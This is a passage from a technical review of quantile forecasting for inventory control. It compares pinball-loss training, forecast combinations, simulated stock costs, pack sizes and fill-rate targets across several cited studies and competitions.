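Its great advantage is the amount of data. Li and colleagues use the same two datasets, with twelve months of the spare-parts data for training the weights. Across 5,000 parts, that is 60,000 observations, of which about 1,500 exceed a correct 97.5% forecast. A single part would have an expected 0.3. The table gives the scaled pinball loss for the following twelve months of parts data and for 28 days of M5:

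| Data and level | Equal weights | Best single method | Model with nine features | Model with forecast differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 75% | 0.629 | 0.404 | 0.402 | 0.400 |
| Parts 83.5% | 0.609 | 0.447 | 0.446 | 0.449 |
| Parts 97.5% | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| Parts 99.5% | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| M5 75% | 0.569 | 0.561 | 0.516 | 0.511 |
| M5 83.5% | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.453 |
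| M5 97.5% | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.146 |
| M5 99.5% | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

On M5, the model with forecast differences beat equal weights by 13% at the 97.5% level and 21% at 99.5%. These gains are much larger than in the cost experiments, partly because the pool includes very simple methods, which make equal weights a weaker benchmark. One of these methods, repeating the last observed value, has about twice the loss of the best methods at 97.5%. But the model also beat the best single method by 14% and 15% at these levels, which the choice of pool does not explain.

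The gain of more than a third on the spare parts at 75% is less impressive. Bai and Chu's zero forecast scored 0.507 on the same parts at the 95% level, and its loss is proportional to the level. If both studies calculated the scale in the same way, a forecast of zero would score 0.400 at 75% and 0.446 at 83.5%. These equal the lowest losses in the table, so the trained weights would have done no better at those levels than never stocking anything. At 97.5%, a forecast of zero would score 0.52. The trained weights did far better than that, but their gain over equal weights is only 2%.

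Li and colleagues also compare their M5 results with the top three entries in the competition. At 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%, the model with forecast differences had a slightly lower loss than the winner, for example 0.146 against 0.151 at 97.5%. The winner had optimized a different score, with dollar weights and aggregated series, and had not seen the test data. (The winner's losses here are lower than those that Januschowski and colleagues print, so the two calculations must differ somewhere.)

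Removing weak methods from the pool helped Taylor and Wang, but in a test on point forecasts for the spare parts, a rule that drops the worst methods raised the error from 0.562 to 0.600. With 5,000 parts to learn from, the model can give a method almost no weight for most parts and still use it for the few where it works.

Li and colleagues include no inventory test, although their paper's title contains the words "inventory implications". They explain that neither dataset comes with restocking policies. Their quantiles, like those in the cost experiments, are for single days or months, not for total demand over a protection interval. Of the combination studies in this section, only Trapero and colleagues forecast that total. None of these studies carries stock over from one period to the next.

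### Training a single model on the loss

A firm can also skip the combination and train one forecasting model directly on the pinball loss. In *A data-driven newsvendor problem*, Huber, Müller and colleagues (2019) study this approach for retailers of perishable goods. The traditional solution assumes a distribution of demand, which retailers hardly ever know. Large datasets let retailers use observed demand instead, and Huber and colleagues do this through machine learning with quantile regression.

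*Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery* (Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on data from a German online grocer. The data suit this comparison unusually well. Customers fill their baskets before they learn what is in stock, so the records show demand rather than sales. The products keep for only one day, so no stock carries over and the newsvendor calculation is exact. Customers can order up to fourteen days ahead and deliveries to the warehouse take about three days, so the grocer already knows part of the demand when it places its own order.

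The grocer aims for service levels of 97% to 99%. Ulrich and colleagues used 97%, which makes a missing unit cost 32.3 times as much as a leftover one. They tested five products (tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and minced meat) over a year of daily demand. Each month they refitted every model on the previous twelve months, using twelve features such as price, recent demand and the orders already received.

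Two of the models, linear quantile regression and quantile regression forests, produce the 97% quantile without assuming a distribution. The first is trained on the pinball loss, and the second computes quantiles from an ensemble of decision trees. The main alternative was a family of models called GAMLSS, which assume a distribution but let both its mean and its spread depend on the features. Ulrich and colleagues tried normal, gamma, Poisson and two negative binomial versions.

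For every product, one of the GAMLSS versions had the lowest cost, up to 25% below an ordinary linear regression with normal errors. The quantile models also did very well. On grapes, they came closer to the 97% target than the models that assume a distribution. The forest was the only model to exceed the target. Several models missed it by much more, including the Poisson version of GAMLSS, whose variance was again too small.

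Scarce data at the top of the distribution may explain why quantile regression didn't perform best. A year has about 300 delivery days, and demand exceeds a correct 97% forecast on about nine of them. A linear quantile regression with twelve features and a constant has 13 coefficients, so a model fitted to one warehouse's data for a year has more coefficients than exceedances. A fitted distribution uses all 300 days to estimate the mean and the spread, and gets the 97% quantile from its assumed shape. This helps when the shape is about right, but the Poisson results show how badly it can do when the shape is wrong.

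The comparison favors GAMLSS in one respect, because Ulrich and colleagues used the test data to identify the best version for each product. A grocer would have to choose the distribution beforehand, for example by comparing the five versions' pinball loss at 97% on earlier months. The choice would sometimes be wrong, which would probably remove some of the advantage over quantile regression. Ulrich and colleagues did not measure how much, and five products would have been too few to settle the question. They recommend research on automatic selection and averaging of models, since no single distribution suited all five products.

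## Checking the forecast against stock and cost

The German grocer's tomatoes and minced meat kept for only one day, so the grocer's cost was proportional to the pinball loss at the critical ratio. Most shops sell products that last longer, order them days or weeks ahead and receive them in cartons. For these shops, the forecast with the lowest loss may not lead to the lowest cost, and the direction of the error depends on how the shop orders.

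### When the loss stops being the cost

Carrying stock over does not by itself make the pinball loss unsuitable for choosing stock levels. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SabreAgent*, study a shop that loses unmet demand, pays nothing to place an order and receives it at once. They prove that if the distribution of demand stays the same, the shop should keep restocking to the quantile at the critical ratio. If demand is about to fall, the best level may be lower but never needs to be higher, so minimizing the pinball loss can lead to too much stock but not too little.

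The unit holding cost does have to change. The gift shop lost $15 on each dated ornament it sold off at half price. If the ornament had no date and the shop could keep it for next Christmas at a cost of $5, the critical ratio would be 25/30, or 83%, instead of 62.5%. If the shop still scored forecasts with the $15 cost, it would choose a level that is too low.

The next order also has to account for leftover stock. *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022) tests this on groceries that keep for about three periods. A rule that accounted for leftover stock but planned using only average demand held over 90% less stock than the single-period newsvendor rule. It also lost more sales, and those lost sales made up a large share of its cost.

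Pinball loss is most misleading for forecasts that fluctuate a lot. Suppose a product sells one unit every ten weeks, and one bad forecast makes the shop buy ten units at once. The loss penalizes ten excess units for one week, but the last unit stays on the shelf for 100 weeks. Together the ten units take up about 550 unit-weeks of storage, compared with about 100 if the shop had bought them one at a time. A forecast that is too low for one week does less lasting damage, because the next order corrects it. The ordering rule of Liu and colleagues therefore charges a holding cost on each surplus unit for roughly as long as it will take to sell. Without that charge, the rule reduces to the quantile at the critical ratio.

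When orders overlap, the outcome depends on what customers do when an item is out of stock. Suppose they wait, and the shop orders enough each week to bring its stock, including orders on the way, up to a target *S*. The shop then ends the protection interval with *S* minus the total demand over that interval. If it pays the shortage cost for every week a customer waits, its cost is again (*b* + *h*) times the pinball loss, with *S* as the forecast of total demand over the interval. This holds as long as the target never drops below the stock the shop already has.

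If customers buy elsewhere when an item is out of stock, the same target is too high. Suppose a shop has 5 units on the shelf, 10 more arriving for week 2, and demand of 10 units in each of three weeks. Today's order arrives for week 3. The usual calculation subtracts the 15 units from total demand of 30 and orders 15. But the shop loses 5 sales in week 1, sells all 10 units in week 2 and needs only 10 for week 3. Liu and colleagues prove that the usual calculation always overstates the shortfall by exactly the sales lost during the interval.

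That excess is small at a 99% target, where the shop rarely loses a sale, and larger at 80%. This fits the result, cited in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026), that topping up to a target stock level is close to optimal when customers wait for out-of-stock items. When sales are lost instead, this holds only if delivery is immediate or a shortage costs far more than holding stock.

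The quantile needed to meet a fill-rate target can be lower or higher than the target. A firm that orders 500 units at a time may reach a 99% fill rate with the 82% quantile, so training at the 99% level would make it hold too much stock. For a product with rare bulk orders, the 95% quantile can leave the fill rate far below 95%.

The higher a firm's estimate of the shortage cost, the more it stocks, but moderate errors in the estimate add little to expected cost. Suppose demand is normally distributed and a firm stocks to the 95% quantile because it believes a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a leftover one. If the true ratio is twice or half as large, the firm's expected cost is only 5% to 6% above the minimum.

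### Simulating the stock

A stock simulation replays past demand under the shop's own rules:

1. Write down how often the shop orders, the lead time, the pack size, the unit costs and whether customers wait.
2. Start with the stock that was on the shelf and on the way at the beginning of the test period.
3. Each week, add the delivery that is due, subtract demand, and record the units left over and the units short.
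4. Forecast with the data available at that point, set the target, and order the difference between the target and the stock on the shelf and on the way, rounded up to full packs.
5. At the end, leave out the first weeks, which no simulated order could have affected, and add up the costs.
6. Repeat the run at several quantile levels.

The simulation needs demand data rather than sales data, for the same reason the pinball loss does. If recorded sales cannot exceed the old stock level, the simulation never shows a benefit from stocking more.

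Here is a short example. A shop orders on Sunday night for delivery on Monday morning, starts with an empty shelf and loses unmet demand. A leftover unit costs 1 per week and a missing unit costs 4, so the critical ratio is 80%. One forecast is 4 units every week. The other is exactly right in five of the six weeks but predicts 12 units in week 2:

| Week | Demand | Steady target | Units left | Units short | Jumpy target | Stock on Monday | Units left |
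|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The jumpy forecast has a lower total pinball loss than the steady one, 2.0 against 2.2, which corresponds to costs of 10 and 11. In the simulation, the steady forecast does cost 11, from seven leftover units and one lost sale. The jumpy forecast costs 20, because the shop needs until week 6 to sell what it bought in week 2.

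If the product comes only in packs of six, the steady forecast costs 24 and the jumpy one 30, so the gap narrows from 9 to 6. A constant target of 5 units leads to the same orders as a target of 4. A target of 3 costs 18, but only because the next order falls after the test ends. Six weeks are enough to show the mechanics but far too few to choose a forecast.

### Comparing methods at equal stock

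Running a method at targets of, say, 90%, 95% and 99% gives three pairs of average stock and achieved service level, which can be joined into a trade-off curve. With stock on the horizontal axis and service on the vertical axis, the better method's curve is closer to the top left. If the vertical axis shows backorders (orders that customers are still waiting for), the better curve is closer to the bottom left. If two curves cross, the shop can compare them near the service level it wants.

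Comparing methods at the same target can give the wrong answer. Suppose method A has forecast errors with a standard deviation of 100 units but estimates it as 80. Method B has larger errors, with a standard deviation of 110, and estimates them correctly. For normal errors and a single period, the results are:

| Method | Target | Average units left | Achieved service | Average units short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
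| A | 95% | 136 | 90.6% | 4.4 |
| B | 95% | 183 | 95.0% | 2.3 |
| A | 98.8% | 183 | 96.5% | 1.4 |

With the same stock, A leaves 40% fewer units short than B because its forecasts are better. A looks less reliable at the same target only because its buffer is too small, so it misses its service level. The shop can easily fix this by raising A's target, but it has to choose the higher target on earlier data because it won't know the achieved service level in advance.

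This problem affects real comparisons. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, simulated stock for 334 monthly industry series from the M3 competition, an earlier contest in the M5 line, starting with 36 months of history for each. The simulated firm topped up its stock to a target level every month, with safety stock based on a normal distribution, and customers waited for out-of-stock units. Achieved service fell below its target at all four lead times, which ranged from one to twelve months.

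MAPA, which combines forecasts made from monthly, two-monthly and longer totals, was among the best methods on the trade-off curves, especially at short lead times. The worst methods included repeating the last month's value and two methods that extrapolate trends, Holt and Holt-Winters.

Petropoulos and colleagues also combined holding cost, service level and the variance of orders into one score, which counts swings in orders as a cost to suppliers. MAPA scored best at 0.93, and repeating the last value scored worst at 1.82, although its forecasts had the smallest average bias. The least accurate methods also did worst on stock, and the methods differed more on the stock score than on accuracy. The evidence is limited for a shop because many of the series are industry totals rather than single products, and the simulation has no packs.

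### Pack sizes and small gains in accuracy

Kolassa argues that ordering in packs often cancels the benefit of a better forecast. Suppose a product sells three units in a week, and one forecast was four and another was six. If the store can only order packs of eight, both forecasts lead it to order one pack when it has no stock and nothing when it has six units.

To show how common this is, Kolassa gives the pack sizes of 929 products at a European retailer. Stores could order only 168 of them (18%) as single units. The most common pack, used for 381 products, held 12 units, and the largest held 100. Kolassa also calculated 97.5% quantile forecasts for the M5 products with six simple methods. Depending on the method, 73% to 90% of the forecasts were at most six units and 88% to 97% were at most twelve, so most would fit in a single pack of the most common size. However, the pack sizes and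 the forecasts come from different retailers, so we can't tell from them how often a better forecast would change an order at Walmart.

The argument is about single orders and is weaker over many. In Kolassa's example, when the store has four or five units left, it orders a pack of eight under the higher forecast but not under the lower one. If all stock levels from zero to seven are equally likely, this happens in a quarter of cases, so the higher forecast still adds two units to average stock, even though most orders are the same.

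Packs do change the best target. Suppose demand over the protection interval follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3, unmet demand is backordered, and the critical ratio is 95%. The 95% quantile is 6 units. If the product comes in cartons of 12 and the shop orders whenever it has fewer than six units, its stock after ordering is about equally likely to be any number from 6 to 17, and it runs out in about 0.4% of intervals. The cheapest rule is to order only when stock is below four, which still gives a service level of 97%. A firm that ignores packs and uses the quantile with the lowest pinball loss therefore holds too much stock.

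Kolassa was responding to Makridakis and colleagues, who had written that "small improvements in accuracy lead to considerable inventory reductions" and cited three studies. Goltsos and colleagues also cite one of these, a 2010 study by Aris Syntetos and others, for the finding that a 1% change in accuracy went with a 10% to 15% change in inventory cost at similar service levels. Kolassa points out that this study used the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company. Of the other two, one deals with aircraft spare parts, which are expensive and don't come in packs, and the other uses cost and demand parameters that are unrealistic for retail. None of the three is about restocking supermarket shelves daily. Kolassa does expect accuracy to matter during promotions, when the quantities are much larger than a pack.

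Later simulations on the M5 data fall between the two positions. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory cost, but that improving the ordering policy could lower it more. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated holding, ordering and lost-sales costs for several popular quantile forecasting methods. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was similar to or higher than the cost of losing a sale. When lost sales cost more, the method with the lowest inventory cost was not always the most accurate one, especially with short lead times, frequent orders and intermittent demand.

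This result is a problem for anyone who scores forecasts at a high quantile, because a high critical ratio means that lost sales cost far more than holding stock. Shops also typically have frequent orders, short lead times and slow sellers, so comparing forecasts only on pinball loss is least reliable there.

The choice of accuracy measure is part of the problem. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports a simulation of spare parts with artificial demand. Two machine-learning methods had the best accuracy scores, but Croston's method, a 1972 method for intermittent demand, and two later variants of it could lead to substantially lower costs.

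### Tuning on simulated results

If the simulation is the better test, a firm could also use it for training. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, did this for the 229 household and personal care products that Trapero and colleagues also studied. They used simple exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast by a fixed share of the latest error. To choose its only two parameters, that share and the starting level, they simulated the firm's stock on past data and picked the values that brought the service level closest to its target, instead of minimizing squared forecast errors. They tested the result on the last 52 weeks.

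The forecasts became less accurate. With an interval of three weeks, the error in total demand rose by 9% at the 90% and 95% targets and by 16% at 99%. The paper's conclusion gives 9% as the largest loss of accuracy, which doesn't match its table. But the average bias fell by between 25% and 62%, depending on the target and interval. The tuned models came closest to the target service levels, and their trade-off curves were better than those of all four versions trained on squared error. They held slightly more stock and left fewer units short.

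The method measures only the gap between achieved and target service, so two settings that both reach a 95% target count as equally good, even if one needs twice the stock. Simulated cost would at least distinguish between them. The gap also changes in steps. With about 121 weeks of training data, a 99% target allows one stock-out, and many settings give exactly one. Kourentzes and colleagues found large flat areas and many local minima in the objective, and had to start the search from many points. They did not compare their method with forecasts trained on the pinball loss, so the study shows that simulation beats squared error but not that it beats a quantile objective.

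#### The winner of the VN2 competition

Szabłowski won the VN2 competition without any quantile forecasts. One machine-learning model, trained on all store–product pairs together, predicted mean demand for each of the next three weeks. It treated weeks with a stock-out as missing data rather than zero demand. The ordering rule had two steps.

The first step projected the stock forward to the week in which the order would arrive, allowing for lost sales. Suppose a shop has 5 units, expects deliveries of 4 and 7 in the next two weeks, and forecasts demand of 6, 6 and 9. It should have 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 units left after week 1 and 3 + 7 − 6 = 4 after week 2. The second step set a target for week 3:

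$$B=\hat D+z\,\phi\sqrt{\hat D}.$$

Here $\hat D$ is the forecast for that week, *z* is 0.967 (the normal quantile at the critical ratio of 83%), and φ is the same for all products. If the buffer is 4 units, the target is 13 and the shop orders 9.

Szabłowski chose φ by minimizing the total simulated cost over the most recent weeks of the training data. This period, about 14 weeks by the proportions in the report, contains over 8,000 product-weeks, which is plenty for tuning a single number. Training nine weights on 28 days of one product uses far less data per parameter. Tuning φ can also compensate for errors elsewhere in the rule. For instance, the projection ignores uncertainty about the first two weeks, and a larger φ makes up for this on average.

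Total cost was 13.2% below that of the competition's benchmark, a moving average with enough stock for four weeks. The result shows that a firm can beat a simple benchmark with a reasonable forecast, correct accounting for orders on the way, and one number tuned on cost. It doesn't show that mean forecasts are better than quantile forecasts, because the benchmark is easy to beat and the contest lasted only six ordering rounds. Szabłowski suggests replacing the square-root buffer with quantiles from a forecast distribution.

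### Aiming at a fill rate

In the October 2026 study of the consumer-goods company that customers judged by fill rate, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues replaced the target quantile with an equation for the expected shortage:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(E-S,0)\bigr]=(1-\beta)\,Q.$$

*E* is the forecast error over four weeks of demand, *S* is the safety stock, β is the target fill rate of 98% and *Q* is the smallest production lot. The distribution fitted to each product's errors has a spread that depends on the size of the forecast.

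A fill-rate target can allow frequent stock-outs when lots are large, so Fernández-Palacios and colleagues added two safeguards. They based the permitted shortage (the right side of the equation) on the minimum lot, even when a product sells more than that in a week, and they capped it at one week's forecast demand. Using the minimum lot raised the average fill rate by 0.5 percentage points and the share of weeks without a stock-out by 0.9 percentage points. The cap changed the target in fewer than 3% of cases and had no clear average effect.

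The test of the method used demand from 2025 and the company's four-week lead time, minimum lots and limited production capacity. Besides the 9.9% cut in average inventory, peak inventory fell by 19.1%, which matters to a company with limited storage space. The share of units delivered on time rose from 96.7% under the old method to 97.4%, still below the 98% target. Two fast sellers with unexpected promotions caused about 35% of the shortage. Without them, the on-time share under the new method was 98.2%.

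The results were less favorable when averaged with each product counted equally. The fill rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than before, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +0.1, so a small loss of service is quite possible. The share of weeks without a stock-out fell from 96.1% to 95.3%. The sample also favors the method, because the test left out the 65 of 218 products for which the method gave no usable answer. These included new products and some that would have needed more than a month of sales as safety stock. The remaining 153 made up 96% of production volume.

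It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from the fill-rate equation. A filter that removes unrepresentative old errors cut inventory by 7.0% on its own. The study describes the filter as applying to both methods but counts the 7.0% as part of the improvement over the old method.

A firm with a fill-rate target can still train on the pinball loss by simulating its stock at several quantile levels, finding the one that reaches the target, and training the forecast at that level. The firm should do this separately for groups of similar products, since the right level depends on order size and on how lumpy demand is.

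### Choosing what to train on

The pinball loss should be the default for fitting anything with many parameters, such as a forecasting model or a set of combination weights. It is convex in the forecast, every period contributes to it, and it needs no assumptions about starting stock. It also equals the inventory cost when stock lasts a single period, or when customers wait and the firm scores forecasts of total demand over the protection interval. The firm should use that total whenever orders overlap.

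Simulated cost is better for setting a few numbers that many products share, such as a multiplier for the buffer or the quantile level. It can correct for pack sizes, lost sales and a fill-rate target, all of which move the best quantile level away from the critical ratio. With only one or two numbers to set, the firm can try a grid of values, so local minima are not a problem. It should then test the chosen values on later data and compare the results with other methods at equal stock.

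A direct ordering rule makes sense when no target level leads to good orders, such as when the lead time is long and many sales are lost. *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this case is hard because the best order depends on every delivery on the way, so the problem grows with the lead time, and that researchers usually look for good rules within a simple family. Its method selects rules by their average cost over sampled demand.

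Unreliable supply is another case. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, about 30% of orders never arrived. Topping up to a target after each loss would cause a very large catch-up order, so their rule also caps each order at a multiple of forecast demand. They set both the target and the cap for each product by simulation. On these tests their system scored 0.51 with artificial demand and 0.47 with real demand, where 1 means meeting all demand with nothing left over. The benchmark's own capped rule scored 0.11 and 0.21. The two systems also forecast demand differently, so the ordering rule explains only part of the gap.

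A firm should switch to a direct rule only if that rule outperforms a quantile target with a tuned multiplier in a simulation on data not used to fit either one. Otherwise, the firm should keep the quantile target with its multiplier, because it is simpler and easier to correct when demand changes.
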